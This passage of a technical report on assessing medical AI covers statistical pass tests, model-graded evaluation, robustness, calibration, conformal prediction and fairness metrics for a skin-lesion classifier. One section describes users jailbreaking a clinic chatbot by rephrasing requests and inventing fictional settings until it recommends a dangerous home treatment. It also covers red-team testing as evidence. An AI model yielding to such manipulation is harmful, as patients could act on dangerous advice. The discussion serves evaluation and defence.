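Waymo had also simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020. Simulation makes huge samples practical and lets testers try situations too dangerous to stage on a road. But testers have to assume that the simulated cases resemble real ones closely enough for the system to fail at the same rate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, that once computers are fast enough to run very long tests, the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment works correctly and can tell right answers from wrong ones.

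A million artificial skin lesions without a miss would put an upper bound of 0.0003% on the miss rate for similar lesions, but no bound on the rate for a type of melanoma that the image generator can't draw. Nessler and colleagues accept some synthetic samples if a strong mathematical argument supports using them in the particular application. Without one, simulation is better for finding failures than for estimating how often they will happen.

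### Products that accept any input

The lesion classifier accepts only photographs of patients' skin. Suppose the clinic adds a chatbot, built on a general-purpose language model, that answers patients' questions about their results. Patients can type anything into it. Mock and colleagues consider it practically impossible to describe a foundation model's possible inputs systematically, which is another reason to test the finished application.

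The clinic can still sample typical use. It could collect the first question of each conversation over several weeks, draw 500 at random and have dermatologists judge the answers. If 15 answers are harmful, the upper bound is again 4.6%. Nessler and colleagues think that a test on typical first prompts could be a basis for certification. Later messages are harder to sample because patients write them in response to the chatbot's answers.

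A low failure rate on typical prompts doesn't predict how well the chatbot will resist a user who searches for bad outputs on purpose, because that user's prompts aren't random draws from typical use. Someone who wants the chatbot to recommend a dangerous home treatment will rephrase the request, invent a fictional setting and try again until it works. This may take ten minutes, even for a harmful answer that no ordinary patient would ever trigger.

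Assessors can hire people to attack the system and report what they tried, how long it took and what got through. This evidence is useful but has no confidence bound, because nobody can list the attacks a cleverer person might invent. The developer can also restrict the input. If patients choose from 40 fixed questions, testers can check every one. For general assistants, Nessler and colleagues suggest testing a more modest requirement, namely that they don't produce unethical content the user didn't ask for.

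### Letting a model mark the answers

Dermatologists can't read tens of thousands of chatbot answers, so many developers have another language model judge them. The judge makes mistakes, and if testers treat its verdicts as correct, their confidence bounds are invalid. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that accounts for these mistakes.

Humans first mark a small random sample of answers, and the judge marks the same ones. The testers compare the two to estimate the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of bad answers that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The judge then marks a much larger sample alone. If the highest acceptable share of bad answers is α, a system exactly at that limit would lead the judge to flag this share:

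α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

The system passes if the judge's flag rate is below α′ by enough to account for random variation in the large sample and uncertainty about the judge's two error rates.

An invented example shows when using the judge is worthwhile. The clinic allows 5% bad answers. Dermatologists mark 1,000 answers and find 30 bad ones, and the judge marks 10,000 more. If the judge flags 90% of bad answers and 5% of good ones, it would flag 9.25% of all answers at the limit. With the margin, the chatbot passes if the judge flags less than about 8%, which corresponds to 3.5% of answers actually being bad. If the clinic had used only the dermatologists' 1,000 verdicts, the chatbot could have passed with up to 3.8% bad answers. Adding the judge's verdicts therefore makes the test worse, mainly because the judge's false positive rate is so uncertain. If the judge wrongly flagged only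 1% of good answers, the chatbot could pass with about 4.1% bad answers, and the judge would be worth using.

Feng and colleagues derive the exact conditions under which a judge helps, and their experiments on offensive comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers agree with the theory. The method assumes that both samples come from the same distribution. It can't correct for unrepresentative questions, and it doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

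### Should testing be the core of an assessment?

Nessler and colleagues want statistical testing to be the "indispensable, mandatory nucleus" of every conformity assessment. They claim that a professionally developed system differs from a careless one only in how precisely its developer defined the domain and whether anyone tested it there. They consider human oversight, logging and protection against attacks important but secondary. They were criticising a 2023 draft of the AI Act, which they thought demanded a huge volume of documents but no testable level of quality. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Requirements and Proposed Solutions for the Assessment of AI Systems* likewise rejects purely document-based assessments of risky systems. The company sells audits and recommends its own procedure as a basis for regulation, so its claim that thorough testing is affordable needs independent support.

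The best argument for their position is that good working methods don't guarantee a good product. One certified company can sell two classifiers of very different sensitivity, because nobody can predict the result of training from the procedure. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar complaint about conventional software in 2011, when they wrote that there was little hard evidence of how well the practices in standards such as IEC 61508 worked. Even that standard's users, they said, disagreed about what following the practices proved about a system's reliability.

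Even so, "exclusively" is too strong. The reliability of a test result depends on the process behind it, and the score doesn't show whether the same patients appeared in both the training and the test data or how many earlier attempts the developer made. An assessor has to learn this from records and interviews. TÜV AUSTRIA's own catalogue reflects this, since most of the 13 sections of its functional requirements cover matters such as data collection, preparation, monitoring and documentation.

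Assessors also have to rely more on process evidence where failures are too rare to count. Littlewood and Strigini point out that practices for preventing and removing faults are evidence that a program may contain none, which is a different claim from a failure rate below 10⁻⁹. The claim that a program has no faults can be plausible for a short program that engineers have verified mathematically, but not for the lesion classifier, which everyone expects to make mistakes.

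How much testing can achieve therefore differs from system to system. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini objected both to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit and to those who used the impossibility of proving 10⁻⁹ as an excuse not to measure at all. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, warns in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that standards are unlikely to require reliability measurement because it isn't practical for every system. Developers who merely follow the standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk where measurement is possible.

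A few hundred confirmed cancers are enough to test whether the lesion classifier meets a pass mark of 95%, so a clinic has no good reason to accept a file of procedures instead. A maker of flight controls can't offer an equivalent test. For such cases, Littlewood and Strigini advise either not using the system or setting a less strict requirement at first and openly defending it as a risk that society is willing to take.

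## Measuring reliability and robustness

In the clinic, the lesion classifier will receive some photographs that are blurred or badly lit, and a few that show something other than a skin lesion. A sensitivity test on ordinary photographs doesn't cover these cases, so Forster and colleagues divide the possible inputs into three parts, each of which needs its own metrics.

| Part of the input space | Example for the lesion classifier | Main metrics |
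|---|---|---|
| Regular cases, with at most minor disturbances | A sharp photograph from the named camera | Error rates weighted by harm, coverage of the application domain |
| Robustness cases, with larger disturbances | A blurred or dark photograph | Loss of performance, robustness radius |
| Out-of-domain cases | A photograph of a tattoo | Detection rate, false alarm rate |

They also assess uncertainty, meaning how well the program indicates when it may be wrong. Poretschkin and colleagues divide reliability in much the same way.

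A developer can improve the result for regular cases without changing the program by moving the borders between these parts. For example, if blur lowers sensitivity, the developer can declare blurred photographs out of domain. The assessor should set the borders before the test and report what share of the clinic's photographs falls into each part.

### Regular cases: weighting errors by harm

Accuracy is a poor metric for clinical use because it gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a false alarm. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, examined 32 metrics and recommended always including one that weights errors by their harm.

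The clinic can weigh missed cancers against false alarms using the trade-off it has already accepted, 500 false alarms for each additional patient treated. Dermatologists catch four out of five cancers that the program misses, so the program must flag five more cancers for one additional patient to be treated. One missed cancer therefore counts as much as 100 false alarms. The table applies this weight to two invented programs and two trivial ones.

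| Program | Accuracy | Missed cancers | False alarms | Harm (100 × misses + false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels everything benign | 98% | 2,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
| A: 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 94.9% | 200 | 4,900 | 24,900 |
| B: 95% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 90.1% | 100 | 9,800 | 19,800 |
| Flags everything | 2% | 0 | 98,000 | 98,000 |

Ranking the programs by accuracy puts the most harmful one first and the least harmful, program B, third. Program A would be better than B if a missed cancer counted for fewer than 49 false alarms, so an assessor should repeat the calculation with several plausible weights for a missed cancer.

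Van Calster and colleagues mainly use a related metric called net benefit, the share of patients who are true positives minus a weighted share who are false positives. They tested ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. At the usual threshold, it flagged 414 of the cancers and 164 benign tumours. Weighting each false positive at a ninth of a true positive gives a net benefit of 0.44. Giving every woman advanced surgery would score 0.43, so at this threshold the model is only slightly better than using no model.

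Its AUROC of 0.91 does not show this. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen malignant case a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. It depends only on how the model ranks cases, so dividing every predicted probability by 100 would not change it, even though no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery.

Van Calster and colleagues also object to fixed minimums such as "at least 90% sensitivity", because the threshold this implies depends on how common the disease is and on the model's specificity. This objection applies less to the clinic's 95% mark, which is based on the clinic's own number of cancers and is paired with a specificity mark. Another clinic would have to calculate its own sensitivity mark.

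### Regular cases: covering the domain

An error rate applies only to the kinds of cases in the test, so the assessor also needs to measure coverage. One way is to list the conditions that matter and count how many combinations of them the test includes. For example, two camera models, six body sites and three lesion sizes give 36 combinations. If 27 of them have at least ten malignant lesions each, coverage is 75%. The other nine may account for only 4% of the clinic's patients, so both figures are worth reporting.

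This count can include only recorded conditions. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that performance can also drop because of features of the image signal that never appear in clinical records. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found models whose overall accuracy concealed a sharp drop in accuracy on particular findings in chest X-rays. The labels in the main data came from written reports and might have been wrong, so the study reproduced its main result on images in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung.

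A program can also get regular cases right for the wrong reason. *CAMEO* (2026) reports that skin classifiers pick up cues such as rulers and dark image corners. It describes an experiment in which Bissoto and colleagues erased the lesions from the training images, and the resulting classifier still beat a benchmark based on dermatologists' performance. An assessor can check for this by covering the lesions in the test images. If sensitivity and specificity both stay high, the classifier is relying on something other than the lesions.

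### Disturbed cases

The basic metric for robustness is performance on undisturbed images minus performance on the same images after a disturbance. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that a claim based on this metric must name the system, the condition and the level of performance required, because evidence about one kind of disturbance doesn't carry over to others. For example, "the classifier is robust" has to be narrowed to something like "sensitivity stays at or above 95% under noise of strength 0.05" before it can be tested.

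Denzel, Brunner and colleagues, in *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, ran such a test on a lesion classifier built with the ISIC images. They added random noise, as a camera sensor might, and changed the brightness. They ran 1,000 simulations on every test image at each strength of disturbance. The last column shows the calibration error, which measures how far the classifier's stated probabilities are from how often it is right.

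| Disturbance | Mean accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, weaker (0.1) | 72.6% | 0.09 |
| Brightness, stronger (0.2) | 71.1% | 0.14 |
| Noise, weaker (0.05) | 71.3% | 0.10 |
| Noise, stronger (0.1) | 69.7% | 0.16 |
| Both, weaker | 69.1% | 0.18 |
| Both, stronger | 67.5% | 0.21 |

The two weaker disturbances together did more damage than either of the stronger ones alone, so testing disturbances one at a time can make a program seem more robust than it is. The program's probabilities also became less reliable as the images got worse, which is when a dermatologist would most need them.

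The table has several weaknesses as evidence. It has no row for undisturbed images, so a reader can't calculate how much accuracy is lost. Accuracy doesn't show whether noise makes the program miss more cancers. The 95% interval for the strongest disturbance is 67.5% plus or minus 35 percentage points, which extends above 100%. Denzel and colleagues wanted to demonstrate the method rather than build a good classifier, but an assessor would have to send these results back.

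Averaging results over several strengths of disturbance can hide the point at which a program fails. *AgroVisNet* (2026) tested a crop-disease classifier at five strengths of noise. Its accuracy was 99.57% on clean images and 97.11% at the second strength, then fell to 67.33% at the third and 20.16% at the fifth. A clinic can make better use of the strongest disturbance at which the program still reaches its pass mark, compared with the disturbances its own cameras produce.

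Good results on clean images don't guarantee robustness either. *Look at What Matters* (2026) compared methods for grading diabetic eye disease on three datasets that the models had not seen in training. It scored each method on agreement with the correct grades, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Clean images | Loss under blur | Loss under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.648 | 0.053 | 0.065 |
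| EvidOrd | 0.650 | 0.099 | 0.089 |
| New method without its robustness component | 0.690 | 0.081 | 0.056 |
| New method in full | 0.704 | 0.004 | 0.036 |

The first two methods perform almost equally well on clean images, but EvidOrd's performance drops nearly twice as much under blur. The new method without its robustness component beats both on clean images, but its performance still drops more under blur than that of standard training.

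How much loss is acceptable depends on the risk. A classifier for mpox, a disease that causes skin lesions, lost the most accuracy under blur, falling to about 89.5%, and *FOSSIL* (2025) describes its performance as well within clinically acceptable limits. The lesion clinic could instead judge the loss by how many patients it affects. Suppose sensitivity is 97% on sharp photographs and 93% on blurred ones, and a tenth of photographs are blurred. Overall sensitivity is 96.6%, which is above the pass mark, but for the 200 cancer patients with blurred photographs it is below the mark. The clinic could have the program reject blurred photographs so that staff can retake them.

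### Local robustness and certified radii

A stricter approach considers every possible small change to an image. In the definition that Mattioli and colleagues give, a model *M* is locally robust at an input *x* if its answer stays the same for every input *x′* within a distance δ:

if d(*x*, *x′*) ≤ δ, then *M*(*x*) = *M*(*x′*)

The definition requires the answer to stay the same, not to be correct, so the program that labels everything benign is perfectly robust in this sense. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) found a similar problem in models that answer yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, where some answers were consistent but didn't depend on the image. In one model, 99.6% of these answers were correct, against 26.1% of the answers in the category the study calls ideal. "Yes" was the right answer to 81% of the questions, so a model could score well by saying "yes" without using the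 image. Robustness therefore has to be reported together with correctness, for example as the share of test images for which the program's answer is both correct and provably stable.

A certified robustness radius is a distance within which a model has been proved locally robust at a particular image. No change to the image within that distance can alter the model's answer, even if an attacker chooses it. Some methods guarantee this only with a stated probability.

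The guarantee may not cover even a slight change in brightness. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, which here run from 0 to 1. A common way to measure the distance between two versions of it is to square the change in each number, add up the squares and take the square root. If the certified radius is 0.5, brightening the whole photograph by only 0.0013 reaches that limit. A brightness change of 0.1, the weaker one in the Zurich test, is a distance of about 39, almost 80 times the radius, so the proof does not apply. The program may still give the right answer at that distance, but the certificate is no evidence that it will.

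The radius also applies only to one image, not to the next patient's photograph, and only to one way of measuring distance. A slight rotation or a hair across the lesion can change the pixel values a lot, even though a dermatologist would hardly notice it.

### Random noise and deliberate attacks

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of robustness to input changes within a given distance. Probabilistic robustness is the share of random changes that leave the answer correct. Adversarial robustness depends on whether any change makes the answer wrong, because an attacker will look for one.

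Suppose one in a billion of the possible changes makes the program call a melanoma benign. A tester who tries 1,000 random changes has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding such a case, and will almost certainly report a robustness of 100%. An attacker who knows the model can calculate which direction of change increases its error most, and may need only a few steps to find one. More random tests would make the estimate of probabilistic robustness more precise, but they wouldn't measure resistance to attack.

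Testers can attack the model themselves, but the share of images on which known attacks fail may overstate its adversarial robustness, since a better attack may exist. The share of images on which the model is proven robust may understate it, so the true value lies between the two.

Zhang and colleagues compared 229 models trained in different ways. Training on deliberately harmful changes usually improved resistance to random noise as well, often more than methods designed for noise. Training for noise didn't give the same protection against attacks. However, training on harmful changes also lowered accuracy on undisturbed images, which for the clinic could mean more missed cancers every day in exchange for protection against an attack that may never happen. None of the seven datasets was medical, so a developer would have to measure the loss of accuracy again on skin lesions. Whether the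 protection justifies that loss depends on who could alter the photographs before they reach the program.

### Inputs from outside the domain

A skin-lesion classifier with only two labels will label a tattoo either benign or malignant. To prevent this, developers can add a detector that rejects out-of-domain inputs. The detection rate is the share of out-of-domain inputs it rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of suitable inputs it rejects.

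Suppose staff submit 1,000 unsuitable photographs a year in addition to the 100,000 suitable ones. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate rejects 950 unsuitable photographs and 5,000 suitable ones, so 84% of its rejections are mistakes. This may be tolerable if a rejection simply means that the dermatologist decides without the program.

Rejections can also make the classifier look better than it is. If the detector rejects 100 of the 2,000 malignant lesions and the classifier flags 95% of the rest, it flags 1,805, or about 90% of the 2,000. The developer should report both percentages and say what happens to patients whose photographs the detector rejects.

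The detection rate depends heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the testers choose. Tattoos, for example, are easy to detect. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* notes that detectors based on distance from familiar data find stark outliers but struggle with subtle differences in how an image was taken, even when these differences make the classifier worse. A new camera that shifts the colours slightly creates this kind of difference, so the test set should include photographs from cameras the developer didn't use when building the detector.

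### Calibration

Dermatologists may treat a lesion differently if a program gives it a 40% probability of being malignant rather than 5%. If the program is well calibrated, about 40% of the lesions it gives a 40% probability will turn out to be malignant. To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), evaluators group lesions by predicted probability, find the gap between the average prediction and the actual share of malignant lesions in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Here is an invented example with 10,000 lesions.

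| Average prediction | Lesions | Cancers predicted | Cancers found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9,000 | 45 | 18 | 0.3 points |
| 5% | 700 | 35 | 42 | 1 point |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 60 | 10 points |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 80 | 10 points |

The ECE is (9,000 × 0.3 + 700 × 1 + 200 × 10 + 100 × 10) / 10,000, or 0.64 percentage points. The predictions for the 300 most suspicious lesions are off by ten points, but the ECE still looks excellent because the thousands of obviously benign lesions outweigh them, much as they do with accuracy. The result also depends on the grouping. Merging the first two rows lowers the ECE to 0.5 points, because one row's overestimate partly cancels the other's underestimate.

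A program that gives every lesion a 2% probability has an ECE of zero in this clinic but is useless. The assessor therefore also needs to measure how well the program separates cancers from benign lesions. Conversely, ADNEX separated tumours well, but there were 23% more cancers than it had predicted. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a plot of predictions against outcomes over any single calibration figure, because a plot shows where the errors are.

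The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for cancer and 0 for no cancer. It reflects both calibration and separation, and lower is better. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible labels. With two labels, it is 1 bit for a 50–50 prediction and about 0.08 bits for 99–1. Calculating it doesn't require true diagnoses, but it comes from the same probabilities as the prediction, so a program that is confidently wrong will also have low entropy.

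### Why high confidence is not evidence

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen label. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained models to recognise broad categories such as "dog" from some of their subtypes, then tested what happened to the models' confidence on subtypes left out of training. A clinical equivalent would be a rare form of melanoma missing from the training images.

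One standard network was right on 91.0% of images from familiar subtypes, with an average confidence of 93.4%. On new subtypes its accuracy fell to 60.7%, but its confidence was still 82.3%. On most of the datasets, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 percentage points and confidence by only 7 to 16. Confidence also became less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones, and standard out-of-domain detectors flagged the new subtypes only weakly.

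Su and colleagues then degraded familiar images until accuracy had fallen by the same amount as it had for the new subtypes. Confidence dropped by 17.3 points on average for the degraded images, compared with 9.9 for clear images of new subtypes. A dermatologist who relies on a model being "99% sure" would therefore be least protected against error when a clear photograph shows an unusual cancer. The experiments used everyday objects, animals and plants, so the size of the effect for skin lesions is unknown.

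### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels, and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. It works with any classifier and needs a separate calibration set of cases with known diagnoses. Suppose the clinic has 99 such lesions and wants 95% coverage:

1. For each of the 99 lesions, calculate a score: one minus the probability the program gave to the true label. A high score means the program was surprised.
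2. Sort the scores and take the 95th smallest as the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. For a new lesion, include every label whose score would be at most 0.7, meaning every label with a probability of at least 30%.

If the program assigns a lesion probabilities of 90% benign and 10% malignant, the set contains only "benign". If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, the set contains both labels, which shows the dermatologist that the result is inconclusive.

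The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. If the new lesion is the same kind of case as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. In general, for a permitted error rate α:

P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

This assumes exchangeability, which *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) defines as a joint distribution that stays the same when the order of the observations changes. A new camera or a different mix of diseases can break this assumption.

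Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is only an average over patients. In the clinic, where 98% of lesions are benign, a method that gave every lesion the set "benign" would have 98% coverage but miss every cancer. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) found a milder form of this problem with seven types of skin lesion. Overall coverage met the target, but coverage was above the target for common moles and below it for melanomas. Calibrating separately on malignant lesions fixes this. For 95% coverage, it takes at least 19 confirmed cancers, because with fewer the method has to include "malignant" in every set.

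The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, whereas a clinic usually calibrates once and uses the result for months. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on images of colon tissue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*. With a coverage target of 90% and ten calibration images, 19% of calibration sets gave less than 85% coverage. With 200 images, this shortfall disappeared.

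Mehrtens and colleagues doubt that the method is very useful with only two labels, because a set containing both "benign" and "malignant" gives a doctor little to act on. A program could reach 90% coverage by returning both labels for 90% of patients, so the share of sets with a single label should be reported alongside coverage. A two-label set could still be a useful signal to refer the patient to a dermatologist, if it doesn't come up too often.

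### Which metrics held up on new data

A model with near-perfect test results can be worthless in a new setting. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models on records from an Indian hospital to detect chronic kidney disease, then applied them to patients from a hospital in Boston.

| Metric | Original test data | Boston patients |
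|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.48 to 0.58 |
| ECE after recalibration | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.68 to 0.76 |
| Conformal coverage (target 90%) | 80% to 98% | 21% to 25% |

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The test was unusually harsh because it had only 97 patients, and seven of the 24 input features were missing and were replaced with typical values. It therefore can't show how much a typical model deteriorates, but none of the three metrics predicted the deterioration in this case.

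*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of data from the COVID-19 pandemic, also found that conformal coverage on validation data was a poor predictor of coverage after the data changed. Coverage was between 83.6% and 99.9% on validation data, but ranged from 12% to 100% after the change. Two standard tests detected a change in every task, but did not distinguish the tasks where coverage collapsed from those where it held. The study cites earlier research on image classifiers in which accuracy on familiar data did predict accuracy on new data.

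A model's confidence can be more informative after correction. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) use corrected confidence to estimate performance on new images without knowing the true labels. They adjust confidence separately for each class, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. They fit the adjustment on labelled images from the original source, so that average confidence matches actual performance, and then apply it to the new images. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, the method beat earlier ones, with 43% less estimation error in real-world classification. It can also estimate sensitivity.

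Li and colleagues mainly studied changes in how images are taken, where confidence tends to fall along with accuracy. Su and colleagues' results suggest that the method would do worse with a new type of lesion, because confidence then stays too high. A clinic could use such estimates to notice that a new camera is reducing accuracy, but it still needs confirmed diagnoses from its own patients to find out how many cancers the program misses. It can also use those diagnoses to recalibrate a conformal predictor. When Mehrtens and colleagues moved a tumour classifier to new hospitals, coverage fell below the target, and recalibrating on 1,000 local images restored it.

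## Measuring fairness

A lesion classifier can meet its pass marks for the clinic's patients overall and still miss many more cancers in one group than in the others. Dozens of fairness metrics could reveal this, but some conflict with one another. Before choosing a metric, the assessor has to decide which groups to compare, which harm matters most and what equal treatment means for this use.

### Groups, harms and equal treatment

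Poretschkin and colleagues start from the characteristics protected by German equal-treatment law, such as ethnic origin, gender, disability and age. Developers then have to add any other group the application might put at a disadvantage and state which differences in treatment are acceptable. In the catalogue's example, an insurer may have good reason to charge by age, but car insurance shouldn't cost more because of the driver's gender. Similarly, the lesion classifier may treat a mole as more suspicious in an older patient if cancer is more common at that age, but no comparable reason would justify missing more melanomas on dark skin.

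Some unfair systems withhold a benefit, such as a job interview. Others work less well for some people, as when speech recognition fails with certain accents. The lesion classifier belongs mainly to the second kind, because flagging a lesion helps only patients who have cancer and may lead to a needless biopsy for those who don't.

The borders between groups also affect the result. Dermatologists often record skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (always burns, never tans) to type VI (never burns). Critics object that it divides light skin more finely than dark skin. In *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*, Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025) trained several classifiers with finer and coarser versions of the scale and found that the grouping affected both performance and bias. They recommend replacing the scale. NICE, which advises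 England's National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and devices, heard similar advice when it assessed DERM, an AI system that sorts suspicious skin lesions. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, clinical experts wanted studies to measure skin tone with a spectrophotometer, an instrument that measures melanin more accurately.

### Four definitions

Suppose the assessor compares groups A and B. In the formulas, P(flag | A) is the share of lesions in group A that the program flags. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines the following three criteria under slightly different names.

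Equal selection rates mean that the program flags the same share of lesions in both groups, whether or not the flags are correct:

P(flag | A) = P(flag | B)

Equal error rates mean that patients with the same true diagnosis face the same risk of a wrong answer. This takes two equations, one for misses and one for false alarms:

P(no flag | malignant, A) = P(no flag | malignant, B)

P(flag | benign, A) = P(flag | benign, B)

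Equal predictive value means that a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups:

P(malignant | flag, A) = P(malignant | flag, B)

Individual fairness compares people instead of groups and requires similar treatment for similar individuals. A common formula says that the program's outputs for patients *x* and *y* may differ by no more than the patients themselves do:

D(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ d(*x*, *y*)

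Here D is the difference between the outputs and d is the difference between the patients. Choosing d is the hard part. If d compares the pixels of two photographs, the same melanoma on light and dark skin counts as two very different cases, and the formula allows the program to treat them differently. A useful d would ignore skin colour and keep everything medically relevant, and specialists would have to agree on what is relevant.

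### Why two of the definitions conflict

Suppose a fifth of the clinic's 100,000 lesions are on dark skin, and cancer is rarer among them. The program has 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups, so the groups have the same false-negative and false-positive rates.

| | Lighter skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions a year | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Malignant lesions | 1,840 (2.3%) | 160 (0.8%) |
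| Cancers flagged | 1,748 | 152 |
| False alarms | 7,816 | 1,984 |
| Share of lesions flagged | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 18.3% | 7.1% |

A flag on lighter skin is more than twice as likely to be correct. The program treats patients with the same diagnosis alike, but the dark-skinned group has fewer cancers to find and about the same share of false alarms. Chouldechova expresses the relationship in one equation, where *p* is the share of lesions that are malignant, PPV the predictive value, FPR the false alarm rate and FNR the miss rate:

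FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Two groups with different *p* can have the same PPV and the same FNR, but only if their false alarm rates differ, as *Fairness Metrics* (2020) also points out. To raise the PPV on dark skin to 18.3% without missing more cancers, the program would have to cut its false alarms there from 1,984 to about 680. This would require a specificity of 96.6%, compared with 90% on lighter skin.

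Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for programs that give probabilities. They required the probabilities to be well calibrated in each group, and the average score to be the same in both groups for people with the condition and for people without it. A program can meet all these requirements only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal rates of the condition, and it can come close only if one of these exceptions nearly holds. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes a further exception to Chouldechova's result, for a program that never raises a false alarm.

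The best-known dispute over measuring fairness concerns COMPAS, a program that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova shows that both findings can be true because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

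### What a screening tool should equalise

Equal sensitivity matters most in the clinic, since a missed cancer is the worst error the program can make. Similar false alarm rates come next. Equal selection rates would be pointless. To flag 12% of lesions on dark skin, the program would have to flag about 255 more of them, and at most eight of those could be cancers because it misses only eight. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates suitable for hiring and admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

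The unequal predictive value can still affect how doctors use the program. If dermatologists notice that 13 out of 14 flags on dark skin are wrong, they may start to dismiss those flags, and patients with dark skin would be worse off even though the program's sensitivity is equal across groups. The instructions should therefore give the predictive value for each group, and the assessor should measure how many cancers doctors miss in each group when they use the program.

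The real difference in disease rates may be much larger than in the table. The NICE committee noted that melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma are 20 to 30 times more likely in people from White ethnic groups in the UK, though the ratio among lesions that doctors refer could be smaller. If doctors overlook cancers on dark skin, the recorded rate for people with dark skin can also be too low, and the program's measured sensitivity for them may be too high.

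### Forty cancers

The program passed its sensitivity test with 15 misses in 500 malignant lesions. Suppose 40 of these lesions were on dark skin and the program missed three of them, or 7.5%. With the same kind of upper 95% bound as in the overall test, the true miss rate in this group could be as high as about 18%. On lighter skin, the program missed 12 of 460, or 2.6%, with an upper bound of about 4.2%.

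The overall pass gives almost no information about how well the program works for patients with dark skin. The test allowed 16 misses, so the program could have missed 16 of the 40 cancers on dark skin and still passed. The result also does not prove that a gap exists. If the program were equally good in both groups, three or more of its 15 misses would still fall among those 40 cancers about 11% of the time.

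Even with no misses in 40 cancers, the upper bound on the miss rate would have been 7.2%, which is above the 5% limit. A test for that limit needs at least 59 cancers. The clinic sees 160 cancers on dark skin a year, so collecting 500 would take more than three years.

### Published results by skin type

Tests of real products have the same problem. NICE's committee found that one study of DERM included no people with black skin, and that in another they made up only 1%. An earlier NICE draft, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, reports that people with black or brown skin make up around 3% of all the data. The company's own figures showed no missed cancers in skin types V and VI. That is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on how many cancers there were. With ten, for example, the true miss rate could still be 26%.

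NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)* covers DERM's use at four NHS sites. Its summary reports similar sensitivities across skin types but gives no figures for each type. It calls the analysis exploratory and recommends repeating it with more data.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* reports results by skin type, but they come from stored images rather than patients in a clinic. It tested four applications, including ChatGPT, on 34 images for each group of two skin types.

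| Skin type | Correct diagnoses, all four applications |
|---|---|
| I–II | 34 of 136 (25.0%) |
| III–IV | 30 of 136 (22.1%) |
| V–VI | 25 of 136 (18.4%) |

The decline from the first row to the last is 6.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of almost ten, so it could be due to chance even though it looks steady. The true margin is probably different, because each image counts four times. Sensitivity for cancer followed a different pattern. It was 42.7% for types I–II, below the average of 46.6% for all images, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Reporting only accuracy would suggest that the applications favour light skin, while reporting only sensitivity might suggest the opposite. None of the applications performed well enough for clinical use in any group.

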